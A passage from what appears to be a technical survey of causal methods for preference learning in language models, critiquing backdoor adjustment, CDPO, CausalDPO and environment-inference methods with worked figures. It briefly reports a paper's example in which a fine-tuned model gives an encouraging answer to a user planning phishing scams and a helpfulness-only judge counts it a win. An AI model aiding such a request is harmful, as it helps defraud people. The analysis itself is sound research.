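Adjustment improves the prediction when the harmlessness share is below about 66% and makes it less accurate above that. It protects against the link between prompt and context weakening or reversing, but it makes the prediction worse whenever the link holds.

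### Evidence from text classification

Experiments on classifying single texts show the same trade-off. In the standard procedure, which Landeiro and Culotta describe, the classifier receives each training example's value of the confounder as an extra input. At test time, when the confounder is unknown, the classifier makes a prediction for every possible value and averages the predictions, weighting each by how common that value was in training.

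One task was to predict where Twitter users lived from their tweets, with gender as the confounder. Without gender as an input, a classifier learns that words typical of one gender indicate a location, because gender and location are correlated in the training data. Adding gender as an input accounts for that correlation, so the weights on gendered words shrink. When the confounder was strongly correlated with the label in the training data but only weakly in the test data, adjustment raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.79 to 0.85.

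The benefit depended on recording the confounder accurately. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled it for a growing share of the training examples, up to 20%, the score fell quickly and results varied more across test conditions. A mislabelled confounder can't fully account for the correlation, so the model fits the rest using the words.

Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, tested the procedure using 4,405 clinical notes pooled from two sources. They trained classifiers to detect mentions of current or past drug abuse. In the training samples, 50% of notes from the first source were positive, compared with 20% from the second. In the test samples, the link between source and label ranged from even stronger than in training to strongly reversed. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall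 curve, which has a maximum of 1.

When the second source had many more positive notes in the test data than in training, adjustment improved the score by 0.04 to 0.06 with sentence embeddings, and by 0.02 to 0.04 with a record of which words occurred. When the original link grew stronger, adjustment lowered the score by 0.01 to 0.02 with either input.

The target makes more sense here than in the refusal example because a mention of drug abuse means the same thing in both hospitals' notes. The source mainly changes how common such mentions are, and a classifier should not use a hospital's writing style as evidence of drug abuse.

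Pairwise comparisons have no equivalent of that base rate if the order of the responses is random. A forum's generosity with praise applies to both responses and cancels out of the margin, so a context can affect a comparison only by changing what annotators value in the responses. Adjustment therefore changes a preference rate only if preferences for the pair differ between contexts. In that case, a developer also has to decide whether an average across contexts is useful. It can be, for instance, if the contexts are countries that should count equally and the assistant can't tell which country a user comes from.

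### What adjustment leaves in place

Suppose voters in one forum choose the longer of two equally good answers 90% of the time, and voters in another choose it 70% of the time. If most comparisons of a certain kind come from the first forum, the raw rate is close to 90%. Adjusting for the forum with equal weights lowers it to 80%. No choice of weights can lower it below 70%, because adjustment only changes how much each forum counts, and voters in both forums choose the longer answer at least 70% of the time.

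A developer also cannot remove the bias by using length as $U$. Length is part of the text, so the formula would require annotators' judgments of a given 300-word answer when its length is 100 words. No such data could exist, so overlap fails for every response. Removing a bias towards a feature of the text requires other methods, such as penalizing dependence on that feature or constructing pairs of responses.

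### Overlap in preference data

Overlap almost never holds for the texts themselves, because most pairs of responses are judged by one person, in one context. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore apply the condition to features instead. They assume that a limited set of hidden features, such as task type, factual correctness and style, determines the reward. It is then enough for every combination of these features to occur in every context. The phone prompt doesn't have to appear under both instructions, as long as similar prompts with similar responses do.

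HH-RLHF, a public dataset Anthropic released in 2022, fails even this weaker condition. Annotators judged one part of it for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, and the prompts in the two parts differ considerably. If dangerous prompts appear only under the harmlessness instruction, the data contain no equivalent of the 20% in the example. The backdoor formula then has a term with no data to estimate it, and a model can only extrapolate from ordinary requests.

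To measure how much this matters, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an extended version of HH-RLHF, in which other researchers had added synthetic labels so that each pair was judged under both objectives. They built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each. Across these sets, the share of comparisons whose objective matched the type of prompt ranged from 50%, where the two are unrelated, to 100%, as in the original dataset.

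The experiment compared three reward models trained on embeddings from a fixed language model. The basic model received the objective as an additional input. The second computed a shared representation of the text and passed it to a separate output for each objective. The third added an adversary that predicted the objective, to remove information about the type of prompt from the shared representation. The table shows accuracy on new pairs whose objective did not match the prompt, such as responses to a dangerous prompt judged for helpfulness.

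| Matched share in training | Basic | Separate outputs | With adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

With no mismatched comparisons in training, all three models did little better than chance, and the two designs inspired by causal inference did slightly worse than the basic one. When a tenth of the comparisons (about 3,000) were mismatched, the adversarial model gained more than five points. The architecture helps only if the data contain some overlap.

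An ordinary held-out test would have led to the opposite conclusion. The adversarial model's accuracy on matched pairs rose from 66.3% to 68.4% as the matched share of the training data went from 50% to 100%, so it scored best when trained on no mismatched cases. All three models predict each objective's preference separately, so the experiment tests the overlap premise but not the averaging step of the backdoor formula.

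*Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) is an earlier causal treatment that starts from randomised data. It studies single texts with numerical ratings instead of pairs. In its example of confounding, people who like hate speech are more likely both to read it and to rate it highly. Crowdsourcing platforms that assign texts at random avoid this problem.

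Lin and colleagues estimate how readers would rate a new language model's texts from ratings of other texts. They weight each rating by the new model's probability of writing the text, divided by the text's probability of being assigned to a reader, and average the results. Suppose readers saw two texts equally often and rated them 0.2 and 0.8 on average. If the new model writes the first text 10% of the time and the second 90% of the time, the weights are 0.2 and 1.8, and the model's expected rating is ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 + ½ × 1.8 × 0.8 = 0.74. Overlap here requires that the model never write a text that had no chance of being assigned.

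A second version adds a model that predicts ratings and uses the randomised data to correct its errors. The estimate is then unbiased if either the assignment probabilities or the predictions are right. To test this, the researchers trained the predictor on ratings with their signs reversed. A language model that relied on the predictor alone got significantly worse, while one trained with the correction did not. Reversing every rating is a harsh test of the correction, but it doesn't change who reads what, so it tests corruption rather than confounding.

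### CDPO

*Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies backdoor adjustment to DPO. Its method, CDPO, uses recorded contexts, whereas the similarly named CausalDPO has to infer its environments from the data.

They apply it to two datasets. In HH-RLHF, the context is the instruction (helpfulness or harmlessness), which has arrows to the prompt and the label. Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) contains about 385,000 comparisons of Reddit replies from 18 forums, with preferences inferred from votes. Its context is the forum, which also has an arrow to the responses because forum members write them. In both graphs, the context blocks every backdoor path and is not a consequence of the text, so the backdoor criterion holds if there is no other confounder.

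Le and colleagues assume that last condition, and their theorem then gives the backdoor formula. The theorem has no overlap condition, although each Reddit thread belongs to one forum and each HH-RLHF prompt comes with one instruction. For datasets with few contexts, they also weight every context equally instead of by its actual share, which changes the target unless the contexts are equally common.

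For each batch of comparisons, the algorithm does the following:

1. Draw $K$ contexts. For HH-RLHF this means both instructions, and for SHP four of the 18 forums in the main experiments.
2. Insert each drawn context $u_k$ into the prompt, and compute the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses under the policy and the reference policy.
3. Average the DPO loss over the $K$ versions of the prompt, and update the policy.

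The loss on one comparison is

$$-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho_k(y_w) - \beta\log\rho_k(y_l)\big), \qquad \rho_k(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x,u_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x,u_k)}.$$

The preferred and rejected responses are the same in every term, so if an annotator preferred the refusal under the harmlessness instruction, the algorithm also trains the policy to prefer it when the prompt contains the helpfulness instruction.

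### What the printed algorithm estimates

This detail undoes the adjustment. For a given prompt and pair of responses, let $q$ be the raw share of annotators who prefer the first response, and let $s_u$ be the model's probability for that choice when context $u$ is in the prompt. The algorithm draws the context without regard to the label, so the expected loss on the pair is

$$\sum_u P(u)\,\big[-q\log s_u - (1-q)\log(1-s_u)\big].$$

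Each context has its own term, and each term is smallest at $s_u = q$. A model flexible enough to minimise the loss therefore predicts the raw rate whatever the context. In the refusal example, the 100 comparisons become 200:

| Context in the prompt | Standard procedure: comparisons / refusal preferred | CDPO: comparisons / refusal preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 80 / 90% | 100 / 76% |
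| Helpfulness | 20 / 20% | 100 / 76% |
| Average with equal weights | 55% | 76% |

The standard procedure gives each comparison its own context, learns the two rates and then averages them. CDPO learns 76% in both contexts, so the average is also 76%. The policy's writing may still vary with the context, because the reference policy's does, but training adds the same preference in every context.

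Choosing between two contexts by coin toss corresponds to a 50% mislabeling rate for the confounder in Landeiro and Culotta's noise experiment. At that rate, the recorded context provides no information about the real one.

The derivation in the appendix of Le and colleagues doesn't avoid the problem. It starts from the adjusted preference, $\mathbb{E}_u[s_u]$, and writes the loss as $-\log \mathbb{E}_u[s_u]$. It then uses Jensen's inequality to move the average outside the logarithm, which gives the loss above. The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round. The correct version is

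$$-\log \mathbb{E}_u[s_u] \le -\mathbb{E}_u[\log s_u],$$

and the next step of the proof, which minimises the right-hand side as an upper bound, needs this direction. So the slip is harmless.

The more serious error comes earlier, when the proof treats the recorded labels as draws from the adjusted distribution. The annotators chose under their actual instructions, in the proportions of the raw data, so even without Jensen's inequality, the exact loss is smallest when the average of $s_u$ equals 76%.

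CDPO also defines an adjusted reward as the average of the rewards under each context, which isn't the same as averaging probabilities. Rates of 90% and 20% correspond to margins of 2.20 and −1.39. The average margin is 0.41, which gives a probability of 60%, while averaging the rates directly gives 55%.

A developer could repair the method by keeping each comparison's own context during training and then averaging the predicted probabilities. Alternatively, the developer could leave the context out of the prompt and weight each comparison by $P(u)/P(u \mid x,y_1,y_2)$. In the example, the harmlessness comparisons would get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and the helpfulness ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and the weighted share preferring the refusal would be 55%. Neither repair works on the original HH-RLHF data if dangerous prompts never come with the helpfulness instruction, because there would be no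 such comparisons to train on or weight.

### Results on HH-RLHF and SHP

Le and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models with DPO, CDPO and β-DPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts $\beta$ during training. They measured reward accuracy on held-out pairs and a win rate, for which a larger language model judged the fine-tuned model's answers against the dataset's preferred responses at four settings of randomness.

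The paper doesn't give the number of held-out pairs, but every accuracy it reports matches a multiple of 1/256 to four decimal places. With 512 pairs, about half of the values would fall between those multiples, so the test sets almost certainly had 256 pairs each. The third column of figures below converts the accuracies into pairs on that basis.

| Dataset and model | DPO accuracy | CDPO accuracy | Extra pairs correct | DPO win rate | CDPO win rate |
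|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 15 | 52.7% | 54.5% |
| SHP, TinyLlama-1.1B | 60.5% | 63.7% | 8 | 52.8% | 55.0% |
| SHP, Qwen2.5-3B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 15 | 55.0% | 55.5% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 57.4% | 58.2% | 2 | 56.5% | 56.8% |
| HH-RLHF, TinyLlama-1.1B | 58.2% | 60.2% | 5 | 54.7% | 56.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen2.5-3B | 60.2% | 62.9% | 7 | 58.2% | 57.5% |

With 256 pairs, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about 3 points. Comparing two models on the same pairs can be more precise, depending on how often they disagree. A lead of 15 pairs is significant at the 5% level only if the models disagree on fewer than about 60 pairs, and the paper doesn't report how many they disagree on. Leads of 2 and 5 pairs would not be significant at that level however rarely the models disagree.

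All six differences in accuracy favour CDPO, and on SHP it also beat DPO with two or six sampled forums instead of four. These results are not fully independent, because the models for each dataset were presumably tested on the same pairs. The SHP gain may well be real, but if so, adjustment is probably not the cause. More likely, the gain arises because CDPO trains on each comparison with several versions of the prompt, which could make the model less sensitive to wording. The number of forums had no consistent effect, and accuracy stayed between 62.9% and 64.5% across the three models. Training on meaningless labels in place of forum names would test whether varying the prompt explains the gain.

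The win rates are less consistent. On HH-RLHF with the largest model, CDPO scored 57.5%, below both baselines, DPO (58.2%) and β-DPO (59.9%). With a different judge, CDPO came first at 58.3%. For the same model on SHP, CDPO led DPO by half a point with the main judge and by 14 points with another, so the choice of judge matters more than most differences between methods.

The judging criterion is also a poor match for HH-RLHF. The judge compares responses only on helpfulness, even for prompts from the harmlessness part of the dataset. In one of the paper's examples, a user planning phishing scams asks whether password-cracking software is easy to use. CDPO's answer is encouraging, and the judge counts it as a win.

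None of these tests changes the link between context and text. The held-out pairs come from the same datasets as the training pairs, where the raw rate is the best prediction for a model that doesn't know the context. Successful adjustment could not improve on that rate and might do worse, as in the first two rows of the log-loss table, so higher held-out accuracy is not evidence that adjustment succeeded. A proper test could use the extended HH-RLHF data, with training on mostly matched comparisons and testing with the instruction assigned at random. If the derivation above is right, CDPO as printed should have no advantage over DPO on that test beyond whatever the varied prompts provide.

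## Inferring environments that nobody recorded

Invariance penalties need a recorded environment for each comparison, and backdoor adjustment needs a recorded confounder. Preference datasets often have neither. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) note that developers often can't observe who made each choice. In *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020) note that privacy limits can keep environment labels out of a dataset, and that even when metadata is plentiful, it is unclear which items should define the environments.

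Several methods therefore try to infer environments from the data. Some cluster the inputs or a model's internal representations of them. Others first train a biased model, then group the examples by its mistakes.

### Clustering the inputs

A clustering algorithm like DBSCAN, which CausalDPO uses, groups prompts and responses that resemble each other, so it picks up whatever varies most in the text, such as topic, language or format. It finds annotator groups only if they judge different kinds of text. If groups A and B each judge a random sample from the same set of pairs, the text doesn't show which group made a comparison.

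Clusters can also make a stable feature look unstable. In the pooled comparisons from groups A and B, the winner is both better and longer in 64% of pairs, only better in 16%, only longer in 16% and neither in 4%. If the algorithm separates pairs in which the better answer is longer from pairs in which it is shorter, the better answer wins 94% of the time in the first cluster (64/68) and 50% in the second (16/32). A model that uses only quality would therefore fail the test of invariant risk minimization (IRM), even though both annotator groups choose the better answer 80% of the time.

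A model that uses both features would pass. Anyone who knows the full text also knows its cluster, so learning the cluster can't change the prediction. The full model therefore meets IRM's condition for any clusters computed from the inputs, and it also has the lowest loss. With a flexible model, IRM on such clusters just returns the result of ordinary training. (A penalty that compares output distributions, such as MMD, can still change the model.)

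*ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation in which the spurious feature's link to the label varied by location. Accuracy in the worst test environment was 77% when environments were inferred from location, 26% when they were inferred from the inputs, and 17% with ordinary training.

### Sorting by a biased model's mistakes

Creager and colleagues' method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), uses the labels as well as the inputs:

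1. Train a reference model in the ordinary way.
2. Keep the reference model fixed, and divide the training examples between two environments so that it violates IRM's condition as badly as possible.
3. Train a new model from scratch on those environments, using IRM or worst-case training.

For a preference model, the second step amounts to separating the pairs that the reference model ranks correctly from those it ranks incorrectly. A pair with margin $m$ contributes $-(1-\sigma(m))\,m$ to the gradient in IRM's penalty, which is negative if the pair is ranked correctly and positive if it isn't. Contributions of opposite sign partly cancel within an environment, so the penalty is largest when one environment contains all the correctly ranked pairs and the other contains the rest.

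Suppose the reference model always picks the longer answer. The pooled comparisons from groups A and B then split into one environment of pairs that the longer answer won and another of pairs that it lost. Length agrees with the label in every pair in the first environment and in none in the second, while quality agrees with it in 80% of pairs in both. IRM would drop length and keep quality, as intended.

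This success depends on the two features being independent among winners. Suppose instead that the winner is both better and longer in 70% of pairs, and each of the other three combinations accounts for 10%. Splitting the pairs by whether the longer answer won now gives environments in which the better answer wins 87.5% and 50% of the time, so quality looks unstable too. Lin, Tan and colleagues prove that a method that can assign examples by their inputs and labels can always produce this effect. It only has to put the pairs that the better answer won in one environment and the rest in the other.

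EIIL nonetheless did well in several experiments. In the first task below, the colour of a handwritten digit predicted the label in training but usually predicted the wrong one in the test. In the second, the background usually matched the type of bird. The third task was to detect toxic comments, some of which mentioned particular identity groups.

| Task and measure | Ordinary training | EIIL | Recorded groups |
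|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Birds, accuracy in the worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| Toxic comments, accuracy in the worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

EIIL beat IRM trained on the recorded environments on the digits because the environments it inferred differed more sharply in how colour related to the label. On the comments, Creager and colleagues tuned every method by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so even EIIL needed some group labels.

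EIIL depends on the reference model learning the spurious feature. In the standard digit task, 25% of labels are flipped at random, which makes colour a better predictor than shape, so the reference model learns colour. When Creager and colleagues flipped fewer than 10%, the reference model learned shape, and EIIL failed.

A reference model for preferences may well learn both quality and length. Ordinary training on the pooled comparisons gives the two features equal weight, so the model is confidently wrong only when the winning answer is both worse and shorter, and its mistakes are evidence against both features.

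### Two worlds with the same data

A better clustering algorithm or reference model would not solve the underlying problem. Suppose half the comparisons come from each of two hidden groups, and consider two possible worlds.

| How often the winner is | World 1: group A / group B | World 2: group A / group B | Pooled data in either world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better answer | 80% / 80% | 90% / 70% | 80% |
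| The longer answer | 90% / 70% | 80% / 80% | 80% |

If the two features are independent among winners within each group, their combinations also have the same frequencies in both worlds (64%, 16%, 16% and 4%). An algorithm that receives only the pooled comparisons must therefore treat the two worlds alike, no matter how many comparisons there are. If the unstable feature later agrees with the label only 30% of the time, a model that relies on quality alone would score 80% in the first world and 30% in the second.

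Lin, Tan and colleagues prove that this problem is general. For any data with a core and a spurious feature, they construct another process that swaps the two features' roles. It draws the spurious feature first, then the label given that feature, and finally the original core feature given both. The resulting data have the same distribution as the original data.

They also built a reversed version of the coloured-digit task, in which the label depended on colour and shape was the unstable cue. In both tests, the unstable cue agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

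| Method | Environments recorded? | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 15% | 80% |
| EIIL | No | 67% | 18% |
| IRM | Yes | 66% | 85% |

EIIL treated shape as the stable feature both times, which was correct for the original benchmark. Good results on one dataset can therefore come from an assumption that happens to suit that dataset.

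*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) makes the same argument for graph data such as molecules. In its example, one parameter is 0.2 in both environments, while another is 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other, so both average 0.2 when the environments are pooled. Two existing methods for inferring environments did worse than ordinary training in its experiments.

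### What can break the tie

The method in *ZIN* learns to divide the data into environments using a recorded metadata variable, such as time or location, and chooses the division that most increases the invariance penalty. The variable must provide no further information about the label once the core features are known. For every spurious feature, some division by the variable must also change that feature's relationship to the label.

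In one experiment, the task was to predict whether people in photographs were smiling, when smiling was correlated with gender in the training data. The method was given other annotations, such as "young" or "eyeglasses", but not gender. Its worst-case accuracy was 48% with one annotation, 63% with four and 67% with seven. Ordinary training reached 48%, and IRM with gender recorded reached 75%.

The date of a comparison could help infer environments in preference data if annotators' taste for length drifted while their regard for quality stayed the same. It would not work if new guidelines had led annotators to give accuracy more weight, because the date would then affect how quality relates to the label.

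If the hidden environments are groups of people, it may be enough to know which labels came from the same person. In world 1, an annotator who judges two pairs has a 65% chance of picking the longer answer both times (the average of 0.9² and 0.7²). That chance would be 64% if every annotator picked the longer answer at the same 80% rate. The chance of picking the better answer both times is exactly 64%, and in world 2 the two figures are swapped. The difference is small, but about 1,000 annotators with two labels each would make it two standard errors.

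Shirali and colleagues use the same calculation to estimate how much preferences vary between types of user, and prove that standard estimators can't do this with anonymous labels. They want DPO to follow the average reward across user types rather than to ignore a spurious feature.

Disagreement in anonymous data can also come from people who have no preference but have to choose. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) tries to distinguish this from lasting differences between people. Linking labels from the same person helps, because one person's random choices are not correlated with each other. For groups whose tastes do differ, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes another remedy, collecting richer feedback than a choice between two responses, such as preferences among three.

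**Assumptions about the features.** A developer who knows which feature is length, and wants the model to ignore it, can penalise dependence on it without inferring any environments. If nobody can name the features, the developer may assume that one kind is always more strongly linked to the label. The paper on graphs makes an assumption of this kind, which requires the same feature to be the stronger one in every environment. Neither world in the table meets that requirement, because length is more strongly linked to the label than quality is in one group, and less strongly in the other.

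EIIL assumes that ordinary training picks up the spurious feature. Creager and colleagues got better results on the bird photographs when they stopped training the reference model early, and they suspect that models learn easy cues such as background colour first. However, the easy cue may not be the spurious one. Length and refusals are both easy to detect, but a refusal may be exactly what an annotator was asked to reward.

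### Adjusting for an inferred environment

Backdoor adjustment has a separate problem with inferred environments. Suppose a clustering algorithm puts the question about breaking into a phone in a "security" cluster that contains 30% of the dataset. The backdoor formula averages the rates at which annotators would prefer the refusal in each cluster, weighted by cluster size. But this prompt and its responses always fall in the security cluster, so there are no data for the other 70% of the weight. Overlap fails in this way for every text, and more data can't help. We can estimate only the rate in the prompt's own cluster, which is the raw rate of 76%.

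Assigning each text to a cluster at random, with probabilities that depend on the text, restores overlap but does not change the estimate. *Multiple Causal Inference with Latent Confounding* (2018) points out that even a random function of the treatments contains no new information about the outcome. The refusal would win 76% of the time in every cluster, so the weighted average would also be 76%.

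Environments can also be defined by whether a reference model picked the preferred answer in each pair. If the model is right on 80% of pairs, its choice always wins in one environment and never in the other, so the adjustment formula gives its choice an 80% chance of winning on every pair. If the model always picks the longer answer, adjustment reproduces the length bias.

Statisticians debated this problem after Wang and Blei proposed the "deconfounder" in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018). The method estimates the effects of many treatments at once, such as the effect of each cast member on a film's revenue. It infers a substitute for the hidden confounder from patterns in the treatments, then adjusts for that substitute. Imai and Jiang (2019), in *Discussion of "The Blessings of Multiple Causes" by Wang and Blei*, object that the substitute is a function of the treatments, so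 conditioning on the treatments already determines its value. *Comment* (2019) likewise argues that the treatments can't serve both as measurements of the confounder and as the causes under study.

Wang and Blei's theory avoids this problem partly by assuming that the outcome is the sum of a treatment effect and a confounder effect. That assumption doesn't help with pairwise comparisons, where a context matters only if it changes what annotators value in the responses.

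*Towards Clarifying the Theory of the Deconfounder* (2020) replies to some critics that their counterexamples violate the theory's assumptions, including the assumption that the treatments exactly determine the substitute confounder. *Comment on "Blessings of Multiple Causes"* (2019) had already objected that this assumption rules out almost everything people normally call confounding. In preference data, it would require that an annotator's expertise could be determined with certainty from the text.

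A better answer is to measure the confounder with something other than the text. One option is a proxy, an imperfect measurement such as an annotator's job title or choices on other pairs. Two people who judge the same text can have different proxy values, which makes overlap possible. Imai and Jiang also suggest instruments, variables such as randomly assigned prompts that influence which treatment people receive but affect the outcome only through it. Without further assumptions, however, the instrument needs more than $2^m$ values for $m$ yes-or-no treatments, or over 1,000 for ten yes-or-no features of a text.

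Latent-variable models are another approach, and they specify conditions under which the data determine the hidden factors. *Latent Causal Invariant Model* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2020) separates factors that cause the label from factors only correlated with it. Its theorem requires several sufficiently diverse environments, and its method uses a record of which environment each example came from. The theorems of Ng and colleagues require either a recorded stand-in for the spurious feature or rewards from several identified annotators. All of these conditions require some of the information that was missing.

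### A text-only model as the reference

The reference model can be chosen more reliably for reward models that score answers about images, because a model that isn't given the image can't check whether an answer describes it correctly. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to identify the comparisons that can be settled without the image.

The study used three datasets. In VLFeedback, an AI model judged the answers. In POVID, the rejected answers were correct answers with errors deliberately added. In RLHF-V, people corrected a model's mistakes. The preferred answer was the longer one in 60% of VLFeedback training pairs, 32% in POVID and 68% in RLHF-V, so a preference for length learned from one dataset could be wrong in another.

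Within each dataset, removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average, and text-only models remained accurate after the researchers balanced the test pairs by length. The shortcuts did not transfer between datasets, however. An ordinary eight-billion-parameter reward model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID's own test pairs but 48% on those from RLHF-V.

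The remedy trains a text-only model alongside the main one and multiplies the main model's loss on each pair by

$$w = \frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{main}} + L_{\text{text}}},$$

where $L_{\text{text}}$ and $L_{\text{main}}$ are the two models' losses on that pair. If the text-only model gives the preferred answer a 30% chance and the main model gives it 80%, the losses are 1.20 and 0.22, and the weight is 0.84. If the chances are 95% and 90%, the weight is 0.33. The text-only model is not used after training.

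A pair's weight depends on how the text-only model compares with the main model, although Li and colleagues describe a high weight as a sign that the text-only model performs poorly. If both models are equally wrong about a pair, it gets a weight of 0.5, as does a pair that both handle equally well. The method therefore gives more weight to pairs on which the main model has already gained something from the image, not simply to those on which the shortcut fails.

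They trained one model on each of the three datasets and tested every model on all three, which gives three tests on familiar data and six on unfamiliar data.

| Reward model | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.4% | 68.1% |
| Shortcut-aware | 90.2% | 78.5% |

Smaller models with two and four billion parameters gained 6.4 and 6.8 points on unfamiliar data. Li and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of 64 answers to questions about images. On the MM-Vet benchmark, the answers scored 43.4 without selection. Selecting with the ordinary model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while selecting with the shortcut-aware model raised it to 44.5.

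These results don't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the method uses the extra knowledge that the image should matter and that a model without access to it must be relying on something else. However, a text-only model can also rely on legitimate features, such as clarity and relevance to the question, and the method gives less weight to pairs that the model gets right for those reasons too. Li and colleagues suggest adapting the method to other shortcuts by replacing the text-only model, for example with one that is given only the background of an image. For length, the replacement would be a model that is given only the number of words in each answer, so the developer would again have to name the feature first.

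## CausalDPO: clustering and an invariance penalty in one training run

Zhao and colleagues designed CausalDPO to use all three defences at once. It clusters the training data to infer environments, is supposed to adjust for them with the backdoor formula, and penalises differences between them. In their recommendation task, the prompt $x$ describes what a user has liked so far, and the model writes the title of an item to recommend. In each training pair, the preferred item is one the user later liked, and the rejected item is random.

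The CausalDPO paper's example of a hidden environment is the COVID-19 lockdowns, when demand for medical, fitness and entertainment products rose together. The lockdowns are a confounder that the data don't record, so a model trained on data from that period might learn to recommend fitness equipment to people who buy medical supplies.

### One training step

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model simply practises predicting items that users liked. The preference stage follows. For each batch of pairs, CausalDPO works like this:

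1. Run the language model on each prompt $i$ to get a hidden state $h_i$ (a long internal vector), and project it to a shorter vector $z_i = W h_i + b$.
2. Cluster these vectors with DBSCAN, which joins points that have enough neighbours within a set radius and labels isolated points as noise. The developer sets the radius and the number of neighbours, and the number of clusters $K$ follows from the data.
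3. Find the centre $c_k$ of each cluster, and turn each prompt's distances from the centres into soft memberships:

$$p_{ik} = \frac{e^{-\|z_i - c_k\|}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\|z_i - c_j\|}}.$$

4. Average each cluster's memberships over the batch to estimate how common that environment is, $\hat p(E=k)$.
5. Add an MMD penalty between clusters to the DPO loss, and update the policy:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda \sum_{m,m'} \text{MMD}(P_m, P_{m'}).$$

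Here $P_m$ is the distribution, within cluster $m$, of the policy's score for the preferred item. (Zhao and colleagues also allow a hidden-state vector in place of the score.)

The scale of the projection affects how soft the clusters are. Suppose a prompt lies at distances 1, 2 and 3 from three cluster centres. The exponentials of the negative distances are 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050, so the memberships are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. If all the vectors were ten times shorter, the distances would be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the memberships 37%, 33% and 30%. If they were ten times longer, the nearest cluster would get more than 99.9%.

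This matters because Zhao and colleagues write that the clustering module trains jointly with the rest of the model. The projection affects the printed loss only through the penalty, so training adjusts the projection only to reduce the penalty. It could do this by shrinking all the vectors until every prompt belonged equally to every cluster. All clusters would then contain the same mixture of prompts, and the penalty would be zero for any policy. By contrast, Creager and colleagues' method, EIIL, searches for the environments that most violate invariance.

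The gradient formula in the appendix suggests another reading, in which each cluster is a plain list of prompts with no membership weights. No gradient would then reach the projection, and it would keep its initial values.

DBSCAN also clusters each batch separately, so the first cluster in one batch may have nothing in common with the first cluster in the next. When it finds fewer than two clusters, there is nothing to compare, so the batch gets no penalty.

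### The average that never enters the loss

Backdoor adjustment would need a preference model that takes the environment as an input, and an average of its predictions weighted by $\hat p(E=k)$. Zhao and colleagues describe this average in the text, but the printed objective and Algorithm 1 contain only the ordinary DPO loss and an invariance penalty across clusters. The policy never receives a cluster as input, and the update doesn't use the frequencies from step 4. The algorithm also computes an average input for each cluster, but the printed loss doesn't use it.

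The derivation comes from *Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Causal Intervention* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2024), which predicts labels for the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. Its predictor receives the inferred environment, which determines how much each of the $K$ sets of weights in a layer contributes. A further term in the loss pulls the inferred environments towards equal frequencies for every node, so that they depend less on the node's features. CausalDPO has neither the environment-dependent weights nor this loss term. Le and colleagues' CDPO at least puts a context into the prompt.

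Restoring the average would probably not help much, because adjusting for clusters computed from the text just gives back the raw preference.

### Invariance and sufficiency

According to Proposition 3.2, minimising the objective produces a policy that is both invariant and sufficient. Invariance means that the distributions $P_m$ are the same in every training environment. Sufficiency means that, on the training pairs, the policy gives the preferred item a much higher probability than the rejected one.

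A recommender that uses only popularity can have a penalty of zero and still give the preferred item a higher probability than the rejected one. Suppose it gives each of 90 popular items a probability of 1% and each of 1,000 other items 0.01%, and that a popular item beat an unpopular one in every training pair. The preferred item then has a probability of 1% in every cluster, so the penalty is zero, and it is 100 times as probable as the rejected item. These two properties therefore don't show that the policy has learned what users like apart from popularity.

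The proof has gaps too. The argument is that a large enough $\lambda$ drives the penalty's gradient to zero, so the distributions must match. But the gradient can be zero where the penalty is still positive. The proof also assumes what it needs to show, that some value of $\lambda$ keeps both the penalty and the DPO loss low.

The invariance condition uses the do-operator, although the algorithm doesn't intervene on anything. For a given prompt and item, the policy's probability can't vary by environment, because the environment isn't an input to the policy. The penalty can therefore only respond to differences in which prompts and preferred items fall into each cluster, and some of those differences are legitimate.

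For example, users in one cluster might always choose among 10 equally likely films, and users in another among 1,000. A perfect recommender gives the chosen film a probability of 10% in the first cluster and 0.1% in the second. No policy can do better on average in the second, so a policy can remove the difference only by doing worse in the first. The DPO loss won't prevent this, because it depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected items, and dividing both by 100 leaves that ratio unchanged.

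### The generalization bound

Proposition 3.3 limits the gap between a policy's risk and its measured risk on $n$ training environments. With probability $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

$$2\mathcal{R}_n + B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}} + L \cdot \text{MMD}(p,q).$$

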